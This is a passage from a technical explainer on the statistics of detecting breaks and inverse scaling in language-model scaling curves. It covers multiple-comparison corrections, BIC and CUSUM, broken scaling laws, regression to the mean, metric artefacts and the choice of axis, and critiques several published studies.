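If each segment needs three models, eight models allow only one break, and two breaks would require nine. In many regressions it is safe to find the most prominent break first and then look for others on either side. Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result by Yang that this method fails for breaks in a linear trend, such as those in a scaling curve. A search for two breaks should therefore look for both together, which takes little time with so few points.

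### BIC

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, offers a way to compare descriptions without a test. It adds a penalty for each fitted parameter to a measure of misfit:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

Here k is the number of parameters, including the location of the break, since that is estimated from the data. The description with the lowest BIC is preferred. The justification for BIC assumes a large sample. The corrected Akaike criterion, AICc, replaces the penalty with 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which grows very fast when k is close to n. The two criteria disagree about the eight-size example.

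| Description | k | RSS | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 44.07 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 5.98 | 3.9 | 9.7 |
| Two lines | 5 | 2.17 | −0.1 | 29.5 |

BIC is lowest for two lines. AICc is lowest for the quadratic curve, and it is higher for two lines than for one. Both criteria favour a bend over a straight line, but eight scores are too few to tell whether the bend is a sudden break or a gradual curve.

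BIC can fail badly if the number of breaks has no limit. If eight scores are split into four pairs, a line fits each pair perfectly. The RSS is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so BIC selects three breaks whatever the scores are. With four models, the same happens with one break. Requiring at least three models in each segment prevents this.

### CUSUM

The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed in 1975, keeps a running total of prediction errors. It fits a line to the scores of the first few models, predicts the next score, and then refits the line with that score included. It divides each error by its expected spread before adding it to the total. If the line is stable, the total fluctuates around zero, while a break makes it drift steadily away.

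In the eight-size example, the line through the first five scores predicts 48.5 for the sixth, but the actual score is 43. The next two scores are also lower than predicted. The running total ends 4.2 standard deviations below zero, but the usual 5% limit at that point is 7.0, so the test misses the break. This is partly because the break itself inflates the noise estimate.

Hansen describes CUSUM as essentially a test for a change in the intercept, and notes that a variant using squared errors mainly detects changes in the amount of noise. Neither is a good choice for finding a change of slope in a short curve. CUSUM is better suited to monitoring a long series as new results arrive.

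### Broken neural scaling laws

A real curve may bend gradually, in which case two straight lines are only an approximation. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a smooth formula:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × … × [1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ)]^(−cₙfₙ)

Here y is a measure such as error rate or loss, x is scale, and n is now the number of breaks. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law that levels off at a, and subtracting a gives a straight line on a log-log plot. Each break adds a factor in square brackets with three parameters. In each factor, d is the location of the break, c is the change in slope, and f controls how gradual the bend is, with smaller values giving a sharper bend.

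If c₀ is 0.3 and c₁ is −0.5, for example, error first falls in proportion to x^(−0.3) and later rises in proportion to x^(0.2). Unlike a simple power law, the formula can therefore describe a reversal.

The formula has 3 + 3n parameters for n breaks, which means six for one break and nine for two. Even with one break, it has more parameters than there are PaLM models to fit it to.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to smaller scales and predicting performance at larger ones. On a benchmark of scaling curves, it had the lowest error of five formulas on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next best formula had the lowest error on 14% and 10%. These comparisons had the amount of training data on the horizontal axis, where it is easier to collect many points. They also fitted the formula to seven of GPT-3's eight model sizes and predicted performance at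 the largest. This worked for some tasks, but they say many others would need considerably more than seven points, because results vary more between seeds when model size is on the axis.

A later comparison was less favourable to the broken law. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, measured typical prediction errors on several sets of curves. The broken law's extra flexibility helped on 16 curves showing double descent, where error falls, rises and falls again. Its prediction error there was about 5%, compared with 9% for the best of four formulas that cannot turn. On 192 curves from large language models, most of which did not turn, the flexibility made predictions worse, with an error of about 10% compared with 4% for the same formula.

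### Why a good fit is no test

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments. A version with one break includes the version with none as a special case and always fits at least as well, so a close fit is not evidence of a break.

An ordinary likelihood-ratio test between the two fits has the problem Davies identified. If c₁ is zero, the break's location d₁ and sharpness f₁ have no effect on the curve, so the usual chi-squared critical values do not apply. A valid alternative is to simulate scores from the fitted curve with no break, fit both versions to each simulated dataset, and count how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

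Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks by holding out the few largest points and checking which version predicts them best. This is a sensible way to choose a forecasting formula, but it does not control the rate of false breaks.

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, tried to identify a break from very few points. They trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven dataset sizes from 2,500 to 160,000 materials and three seeds at each size. A broken power law scored better on AICc than simpler formulas for all three of their network designs. The exponent, which measures how fast error falls with more data, rose from 0.15–0.18 before the break to 0.38–0.42 after it, and the break occurred at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 materials.

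To do this with seven points, they used a simplified law with three parameters. Adding a fourth, an adjustable amplitude, would have raised AICc's small-sample correction from 8 to 20. For the full formula with one break and six parameters, AICc is undefined with seven points because the correction divides by zero.

Without an amplitude, the simplified formula fixes the loss at the break, at about 0.83 for one of the designs, so measuring the loss in different units would move the estimated break. The steepening is fairly convincing, since the change in the exponent is large and each point averages three seeds. The location of the break is much less certain, and the agreement between designs is weaker support than it seems because all three trained on the same seven subsets.

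The term "broken" is also used for formulas with no break location. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) models loss against compute as the sum of two power laws and a constant. If both power laws have positive coefficients and fall with compute, the sum can only fall, and its curve gradually flattens on logarithmic axes. The formula can therefore describe a slowdown but not a reversal or a speed-up.

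### Training checkpoints as a longer series

Saved checkpoints provide more points but not more model sizes. One training run can provide dozens, each with its own amount of training compute, but all from a model of the same size. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, fitted laws with one break to 47 checkpoints from models of 22M to 2B parameters. It then tested the predictions on 33 checkpoints from only two larger model sizes, 21 from a 4B model and 12 from an 8B one.

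Checkpoints from one run show how performance changes as a single model trains, while a scaling curve usually compares separate models. A model's performance could dip during training even if finished models improve steadily with size.

The problem is autocorrelation. Each checkpoint has nearly the same parameters as the previous one, so if one scores unusually high, the next probably will too. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 50 checkpoints provide about as much information about an average as 2.6 independent measurements. Long runs of high or low scores then appear by chance, and a test that assumes independence will falsely detect them as breaks.

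Corrections for autocorrelation can hide real breaks. A large jump in level leaves long stretches of residuals with the same sign, which look like strong autocorrelation. Casini and Perron cite simulations by Vogelsang in which one version of the sup test became less likely to detect a jump as the jump grew, and its power sometimes fell to zero.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, show how much the choice of method can matter. They trained a language model on 100 million words and tracked whether it preferred grammatical sentences in the 67 categories of BLiMP. For each category, they used two methods to look for the checkpoint where the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences changed. One, which they call CUSUM, compares the average gap before and after each checkpoint and selects the checkpoint with the largest difference. The other uses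 the ruptures software package to find where the gap's distribution changes.

The two methods often gave different change points. In the nine categories where the model's preference started out wrong and later became right, the average change point was step 20,367 by the first method and step 6,994 by the second, in a run of 30,800 steps. The change points were steps 30,000 and 8,200 for causative sentences, and steps 350 and 6,850 for transitive sentences.

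The first method has a bias that could explain some of this. An average of only a few checkpoints is noisy, so large differences are more likely when the split is near the start or end of training. With 30 independent checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is twice as large when the split comes after the second checkpoint as when it comes in the middle. Dividing each difference by its standard error would correct this. Manna and colleagues instead exclude a few checkpoints at each end, which helps only partly. They also take the largest difference as the change point without comparing it with a critical value, so their method would find a change point even in pure noise.

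The checkpoints were also unevenly spaced, with more of them early in training. A method that uses only their order treats a gap of 250 steps the same as a gap of several thousand, so a gradual change can look sudden where checkpoints are sparse.

Repeating the whole run with several seeds would give much stronger evidence. A researcher could estimate the change point separately in each run and check whether the estimates agree, without modeling the autocorrelation. Five runs that all change near step 7,000 would be good evidence of a break at about that point. If the estimates ranged from step 350 to step 30,000, the change point in any one run would be very weak evidence of a break there.

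## Correcting for the search that found the reversal

The tests described so far correct for searching within one curve for places where it might turn or break. Researchers also search across curves when they test a model family on dozens or hundreds of tasks and report the ones on which larger models did worse. This search is often much larger than the first and needs its own correction.

### False reversals and exaggerated ones

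Suppose a researcher compares two model sizes on 100 separate tasks. The models are equally good at each one, and each difference in score has a standard error of 4 points. On a task named in advance, a 10-point fall would be strong evidence of inverse scaling, with a one-sided p-value of 0.006. But there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 100 tasks shows a fall that large.

The expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance level. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 5% level, which produce about three false positives even if no effect is real.

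Searching also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true fall on a task is 5 points, with the same standard error of 4, and researchers report it only if it is significant at the one-sided 5% level. The measured fall must exceed 6.6 points, which happens 35% of the time, and the falls they report average 9.3 points. This exaggeration is called the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, discusses it as the gap between a selected treatment's estimated effect and its true effect.

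If someone measures the same task again with new questions, the fall will average 5 points, so the effect will seem to have faded. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are extreme partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to a new measurement.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

Results from Saxena and colleagues provide a small example. On eight subtasks of BLINK, a test of visual perception, Molmo 2 4B beat Molmo 2 8B by at least five questions. The table gives the number of questions that only one of the two models got right and the one-sided p-value from McNemar's exact test. The last two columns are for the Benjamini-Hochberg method.

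| Rank | Subtask | Only 4B right | Only 8B right | p-value | Limit with 8 tests | Limit with 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jigsaw | 43 | 12 | 0.00002 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 2 | Visual Correspondence | 29 | 13 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 3 | Art Style | 21 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 4 | Relative Reflectance | 21 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 5 | Semantic Correspondence | 24 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
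| 6 | Multi-view Reasoning | 73 | 58 | 0.11 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| 7 | Forensic Detection | 27 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| 8 | Object Localization | 22 | 17 | 0.26 | 0.050 | 0.029 |

Without a correction, the first three are significant at the 5% level.

With eight tests, the Bonferroni correction used earlier for breaks sets the threshold at 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and only Jigsaw passes. This correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Holm's variant gives the same protection and sometimes detects more reversals. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

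The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit of 0.05 × rank/number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Declare that result and every result above it significant.

With eight tests, the largest p-value within its limit is the one for Visual Correspondence, so that subtask and Jigsaw are significant. The method allows some false findings in exchange for more true ones, which suits a search for tasks worth studying further. The 5% is an average over many such searches, so any one list can contain a higher share of false findings.

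Software often reports adjusted p-values instead of limits. The formula in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides the result by the p-value's rank. If any p-value further down the list gives a smaller figure, the smallest of those figures is used instead. For Visual Correspondence, the adjusted value is 0.0098 × 8/2, or 0.039.

But BLINK has 14 subtasks, and these eight were listed because the smaller model did better on them. Correcting for all 14 raises the adjusted p-value for Visual Correspondence to 0.068, so only Jigsaw remains significant.

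### 10,434 comparisons of vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues did the same thing on a much larger scale. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a family of K models has K(K − 1)/2 pairs and argues that tools for comparing two models are not enough. The 19 vision-language models form 47 pairs within their four families, 28 of them in InternVL3.5. Comparing each pair on 222 subtasks gives 10,434 comparisons.

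Saxena and colleagues counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one. This gave 375 cases, or 3.6% of the comparisons. The first three rows of the next table show their results, and the last shows the result of applying a Bonferroni correction to their published counts.

| Correction | Significant cases |
|---|---|
| None | 133 |
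| Benjamini-Hochberg over the 375 cases | 54 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg over all 10,434 comparisons | 16 |
| Bonferroni over all 10,434 comparisons | 10 |

The uncorrected figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A lead of four questions or fewer can never be significant in this test, so 133 is the total number of significant leads across all 10,434 comparisons. If the two models were equally good in every comparison, chance alone could produce up to 522 significant leads.

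Correcting over the 375 cases is also too lenient, because it leaves out 10,059 comparisons that could have been included if their results had been different. To be among the 54, a case needs a p-value of at most about 0.007. In 10,434 comparisons between equally good models, up to 75 would have p-values that low by chance. The correction should cover every comparison that could have become a finding. *evalci* follows this rule when it ranks nine models, highlighting the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking but applying Holm's correction to all 36 pairs.

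Leaving out comparisons is fine if the reason has nothing to do with the result. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using the same data twice does not always invalidate a test. It cites a narrower rule from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, that reuse is a problem when the test statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Saxena and colleagues satisfy this rule when they exclude subtasks with fewer than 20 questions, but not when they require a five-question lead.

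A valid correction over the 375 cases would first divide each p-value by the chance that, if the two models were equally good, the smaller one would still lead by at least five questions. For Art Style, where the models disagree on 30 questions, that chance is 18%, so the p-value rises from 0.021 to 0.12.

The count of 16 probably understates the number of real reversals. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, so many of the 10,434 were unlikely to produce a false reversal, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be. Nobody can tell from these data which of the other 359 cases are real. The same test in the opposite direction finds the larger model significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

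According to the published counts, the 16 reversals cover only eight subtasks, so they are also not 16 separate discoveries. Four of them come from one model, InternVL3.5 30B-A3B, doing badly on Forensic Detection. In a rerun, that model scored 2.3%, while the 2B model scored 23.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In six of the 16, including those four, the nominally larger model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion on each token.

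Saxena and colleagues call their p-values exploratory because they chose the cases using the same data and the comparisons overlap. Overlap can weaken the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, which holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Bonferroni has no such requirement, so the ten cases that pass it are the safest. Even their p-values account only for variation in the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs, since there is one trained model at each size.

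Hardware also adds noise. Saxena and colleagues reran six of their strongest cases on different hardware with the same questions and settings. The smaller model's lead changed by up to 11 questions, although the average lead over the six cases was 31.5 both times. Of the 375 cases, 259 have leads of 10 or less, so a drop of 11 would erase any of them.

### What other families add

Replication in a second model family can replace much of the correction. Once a search of one family has identified a subtask, testing that subtask in another family is a new test with far fewer comparisons. Jigsaw is significant in Qwen3-VL after correction over all 10,434 comparisons. Molmo 2 has only one pair of models, so its Jigsaw result can count as a single test, with a p-value of 0.00002.

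The 13 subtasks that recurred in at least three of the four families met a looser standard, which required only one case per family. Jigsaw is one of the 13 because it also has cases in InternVL3.5, but its lowest p-value among the 28 pairs there is about 0.04, which could easily arise by chance. Only four subtasks replicate in three families if a case requires a lead of at least 10 questions, and none do if it requires at least 20.

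The replicated subtasks are still the best candidates for a follow-up. Multi-view Reasoning, which includes questions about the direction a camera moved between two pictures, has cases in all four families. Two of its Qwen3-VL cases are among the 16.

### The chain-of-thought recheck

Saxena and colleagues also retested both models in each of the 375 cases, this time with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. The smaller model kept a lead of at least five questions in 96 cases, and the larger model led by at least five in 101. In the other 178, neither model led by as many as five. The smaller model's median lead dropped from 8 questions to 0.

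Reasoning may well help larger models more, but regression to the mean would also shrink the leads. The selection favoured comparisons in which the smaller model had been lucky and the larger one unlucky. A new prompt changes which questions each model gets right, so some of that luck should disappear, lowering the smaller model's score and raising the larger one's. The smaller models did lose 3.9 points on average, and the larger ones gained 5.2.

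But luck is unlikely to explain all 375 cases. If it did, the rechecked cases should look like ordinary comparisons. With the original prompts, the smaller model led by at least five questions in 3.6% of all comparisons, and the larger model did in 47.9%. In the recheck, the figures were 26% and 27%. Unless chain-of-thought prompting greatly changes the general pattern, the selected cases include many where the larger model's advantage is smaller than usual. To separate the effect of reasoning from regression to the mean, researchers would need to run the same chain-of-thought prompts on a random sample of the other 10,059 comparisons.

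After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the 375 new tests, 18 cases were still significant. Correcting for 375 tests is fairer here because the tests used new answers rather than the ones used for selection. But the questions were the same, so the smaller model would keep its advantage on any subtask whose questions happened to suit it.

### Questions chosen because large models failed

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, searched individual questions instead of subtasks. Hakim tested 31 language models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks and selected the 115 questions (7.7%) on which small models (up to 10B parameters) had an average accuracy more than 5 points above that of large models (70B and over). The small models' average lead on these questions was 28.4 points, calculated from the same answers used to select them.

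Hakim writes that "all 115 problems show positive gaps" and takes this as a sign of systematic degradation. But the selection rule removed every question with a gap of 5 points or less, so the remaining gaps had to be positive. This selection also affects the large effect size and the p-values below 0.001 for the difference between small and large models on these questions. Hakim discusses a Bonferroni correction for 18 statistical tests, but that correction does not account for the search through 1,485 questions.

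This selection can create a large gap even when model size has no effect. Hakim reports 10 small models and 11 large ones. If each has an independent 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of 20 points. The small models then lead by more than 5 points on about 40% of questions, and their average lead on those is about 19 points. Only 7.7% of the real questions met that threshold, partly because large models are usually better and partly because some questions are too easy or too hard to separate the groups.

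A single question also provides very little evidence with so few models. If 8 of 10 small models and 5 of 11 large ones answer correctly, the gap is 35 points, which is above Hakim's average, but the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.12 before any correction. The group sizes are also doubtful, because Hakim lists 19 models at or below 10B and only four at or above 70B, and all four are versions of Llama.

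Hakim then tested an explanation, that large models write too much and talk themselves into mistakes. Three small and four large models answered the 115 questions again with the original prompt and with one asking for a brief answer. (Two of the "large" models, at 32B and 67B, were below the original cut-off.)

| | Original prompt | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
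| Small models' lead | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

The 26.3-point gain for large models, which is the main evidence that long answers cause the failures, was measured on questions that large models had failed, and selected failures tend to improve under any new prompt. For example, a model might get 70% of a set of equally hard questions right with any neutral wording, with the wording affecting only which ones it gets right. On the questions it failed with one wording, it scores 0% by definition. With another wording it would score 70% on them, although it is no better overall. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the improvement from selection alone would be smaller in practice.

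The original prompt is not a fair baseline because it was used to select the questions. The models always output their most probable next token, so running the prompt again should reproduce most of the same failures. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error in neuroscience. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the neurons with low activity became more active afterwards. They would probably have found some increase even without the treatment.

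Asking for longer answers reduced the small models' lead in Saxena and colleagues' cases, but so did asking for shorter answers in Hakim's. Both effects could be real, since the models and tasks differ, but regression to the mean predicts a smaller lead in both studies.

This experiment added a second round of selection, because Hakim chose the large models partly for their stronger tendency to overthink. Hakim acknowledges this and therefore treats the 67% reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

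The experiment does show that the failures depend on the prompt. Large models answered many of these questions correctly when asked to be brief, so they had the ability to solve them. The instruction cut the median length of their answers from 197 tokens to 78. But it did not close the gap on BoolQ, a reading test that supplied 34 of the 115 questions, where the small models' lead went from 23.5 points to 24.3.

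Hakim also tried a prompt that asked for the answer with no reasoning, and the large models scored 61.7%, 4.8 points lower than with the brief prompt. Both prompts were new, so both scores should have benefited from regression to the mean, which makes this comparison largely free of the selection problem. The difference suggests that a little reasoning helps, but it is only about 1.5 standard errors even if all the answers are independent.

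The reversals on two of the benchmarks are weaker evidence because they come from so few selected questions. With brief answers, large models led by 7.7 points on 13 questions from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and by 15.9 points on 11 science questions from MMLU.

A better control would be a reworded prompt that does not mention length. If a neutral rewording raised large models' scores on the 115 questions by 20 points, brevity would account for only about 6 points of the 26-point gain. Testing the brief prompt on the other 1,370 questions would also help, because a prompt that improves large models should raise their average over all 1,485.

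### Separating the search from the test

The simplest remedy is to search in one part of the data and test in another. For subtasks, a researcher could run all 10,434 comparisons on half of the questions, pick the 50 largest reversals, and test only those on the other half. The researcher then corrects for only 50 tests, and the gaps measured on the second half are free of the winner's curse.

Splitting the questions in half makes the standard error on each half about 1.4 times as large, but a big reversal can still be detected. Molmo 2's 20.7-point fall on Jigsaw has a paired standard error of 4.6 points on 150 questions. On 75 questions, the standard error would be about 6.6 points, so a fall of the same size would still be about three standard errors.

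Hakim's search selected individual questions, so the data has to be split by model. Hakim would select the questions using half of the small models and half of the large ones, then measure the gap on the rest. In the example where size makes no difference, the average gap in the second group would be zero instead of 19 points. Models from the same family tend to fail on the same questions, so it is better to keep each family on one side of the split.

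The private models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were an early use of whole held-out model families. McKenzie and colleagues also judged whether the effect would appear if someone rebuilt the task from its description, because the submitted questions might be over-optimised.

The separation was not complete, because first-round contestants received their results on the private models and could revise their tasks for the second round. The organisers also used the private results to choose the winners, so the winning tasks' curves on those models are subject to selection too. PaLM's results arrived after the contest had ended, so they are a cleaner test of whether the trends hold.

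Preregistration means publishing the tasks, model pairs, predicted direction and test before collecting the data. It works well after an exploratory search. For example, someone could preregister the 16 significant cases from Saxena and colleagues and test them on new questions. With only 16 tests, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.003, compared with 0.000005 in the original search. Testing the same eight subtasks on a new model family would also show whether the reversals occur beyond the models in which they were found.

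Researchers who do none of this can still publish the number of comparisons they made, including those that found nothing. Saxena and colleagues did so and also gave the counts behind every case, so readers can apply a different correction. When a paper omits the number, a reader can work out how many comparisons the researchers could have made with the result still significant. Under Bonferroni, a p-value of 0.001 is significant at the 0.05 level only if they made no more than 50 comparisons. Comparing every pair of models in a family of eight on just two tasks already takes 56.

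## Checking the metric, the prompt and the model family

A reversal can pass every test described so far and still not be caused by scale. The scoring rule may distort a smooth change, the horizontal axis may put the models in a misleading order, or one model may differ from the others in more than size. Checking for these problems mostly takes rescoring, replotting or new test runs, which need far less compute than training more models.

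### A smooth change and an abrupt score

Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts as right only if every step is right. If each step is independently right with probability p, accuracy is p¹⁰.

| Model | Chance that a step is right | Average wrong steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

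The chance of getting a step right rises by 10 points from each model to the next. Accuracy barely changes over the first three models, then rises by 24 points between the last two. A test for a break could correctly detect a change in the slope of accuracy, even though the models improved steadily.

This distortion alone cannot create a reversal, because p¹⁰ rises whenever p does, but it can when combined with averaging over easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy. A small model gets each step right 50% of the time on the hard ones and 90% on the easy ones, and a larger model 72% and 80%. The average chance of getting a step right rises from 70% to 76%, but accuracy falls from 17.5% to 7.2%. The larger model makes fewer mistakes per step on average but gets fewer answers right, so anyone claiming inverse scaling would have to name the metric.

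Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since only the most probable option counts. With two options, if the probability of the correct one falls from 52% to 48% on every question, accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Modus Tollens is vulnerable to such a drop because its correct answer is always "Yes".

Analysts can check whether the metric produced a turn in the scaling curve by scoring the same outputs again with a continuous measure. Suitable measures include the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. If the turn appears only under the all-or-nothing score, it may be an artefact of that score's threshold.

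Scores near 0% or 100% need separate attention. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 74% chance of scoring zero on 300 questions, so the start of a curve can look flat when it is rising. A curve that approaches 100% has to flatten, and a test for a change of slope may find a break there. Hakim found that every model succeeded on 17.3% of the 1,485 questions and every model failed on 9.8%, so those questions cannot show a difference between the models.

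The chance level matters most for U-shaped curves. A score below chance means something is pulling the model towards wrong answers, and the score can recover simply because the model guesses more. On Negation QA, a model that answered like PaLM 62B on half the questions and guessed on the rest would score 39.5%, almost the same as PaLM 540B's 40%. The recovery is therefore not evidence that the larger model handles negation. Such evidence would require a score above 50%.

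### The mirage argument and the jumps that remain

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many such jumps come from the metric. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with scale. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

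Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those metrics. If 90% of tasks did, 92% would be unremarkable. Their rescoring of Google's LaMDA models is better evidence, because the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score.

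The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench. The score divides the range of a curve by the square root of the median squared step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a median step of 10, so their emergence score is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence despite the final jump of 70 points, because the median of three steps doesn't depend on the size of the largest.

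*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It examined training checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, and found that accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues' clusters of failed and successful runs also remained under continuous measures. The mirage argument therefore explains some jumps but not others, and the only way to tell whether it explains a particular jump is to rescore the curve with a continuous measure.

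### The order of the models along the axis

The same three models can show opposite trends on different axes, as in this invented example.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (zettaFLOPs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 15 trillion | 720 | 65% |
| 13B | 2 trillion | 156 | 60% |
| 70B | 0.3 trillion | 126 | 50% |

The curve shows inverse scaling when plotted against parameters but positive scaling when plotted against tokens or compute. If every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, ranking the models by parameters or by compute gives the same order, so switching from one to the other cannot create or remove a reversal.

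Switching the horizontal axis from parameters to compute can move a break, because it changes the spacing between models. PaLM 1B, 8B and 62B are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis of parameters. They are not evenly spaced in compute, because the 1B model had far less training data. If they scored 30%, 40% and 50%, the curve would be straight against the logarithm of parameters. Against compute, the slope would be 4.6 percentage points per tenfold increase between the first two models and 11.2 between the last two. A break that appears on only one axis is weak evidence about scale in general.

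Scaling curves can also be plotted against pretraining loss, the model's average loss on held-out text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, even when they had different numbers of parameters and tokens. This axis also puts a large but badly trained model among the smaller models it resembles.

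Loss has to be measured on the same held-out text for every model, and the choice of text still affects the comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Measuring loss on computer code instead reversed the comparison. Loss is a safer axis when all the models were trained on the same data.

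### Reasoning length as the axis

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so scale can also be measured by test-time compute, the computation used while answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes several ways of using this compute: lengthening one chain of reasoning, sampling several answers and choosing among them, and searching over partial answers. It argues against treating compute used in these different ways as interchangeable.

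Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied the first of these in nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Their main tasks were:

- **Misleading Math and Misleading Python**, which ask for a simple count, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, after adding irrelevant probabilities or code. The answer is always 2.
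- **Grades Regression**, which asks for a student's grade given facts such as study hours, sleep and stress.
- **Zebra Puzzles**, which are logic puzzles with many linked clues.

They varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they gave the model a budget in the prompt and told it to use the whole budget, and each point on the curve is the average over all questions at one budget. In the natural setup, the prompt had no budget. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and averaged over all questions at each rank. The table shows how many of the nine models they labelled inverse or positive. The rest were flat, noisy or already near the ceiling.

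| Task | Controlled: inverse | Controlled: positive | Natural: inverse | Natural: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Misleading Python | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra Puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 21 | 0 |

Some of the falls were large. On Misleading Math, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both setups, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five distractors. But in the controlled setup, positive trends were as common as inverse ones. The natural setup produced no positive trends.

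The natural setup has a confound that could explain this. Models reason for longer on harder questions, as *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found, and ranking responses within each question controls for that. It does not control for attempts that go wrong on the same question. Suppose 80% of attempts go smoothly, are short and are right 90% of the time, while the other 20% get stuck, run long and are right 30% of the time. The longest of five attempts will be a stuck one 67% of the time. Accuracy then falls from 90% for the shortest attempts to 50% for the longest, even if extra reasoning does no harm.

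The controlled setup avoids this because each average includes both the smooth and the stuck attempts. It is the better evidence that length itself causes errors, and it supports that claim for the Claude models on the two counting tasks. But telling a model to use every token may change more than length, and the zero-budget point uses a different prompt with reasoning switched off. Some of the eleven positive trends may therefore reflect only the step from no reasoning to some, but not the five from OpenAI models, which had no zero setting. In a third setup, which told models that they need not use the whole budget, the Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math.

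Noise from the choice of questions is a smaller concern. Gema and colleagues called a trend inverse or positive only if accuracy changed by more than 2 points (or the grade error by more than 0.05) and the confidence intervals did not overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, 95% intervals don't overlap only when the p-value is below about 0.006, so the expected number of false trends in 90 comparisons is about 0.5. However, they had no label for a curve that changes direction. They labeled Claude Opus 4's controlled curve on Zebra Puzzles positive, but described it as rising, falling and then recovering.

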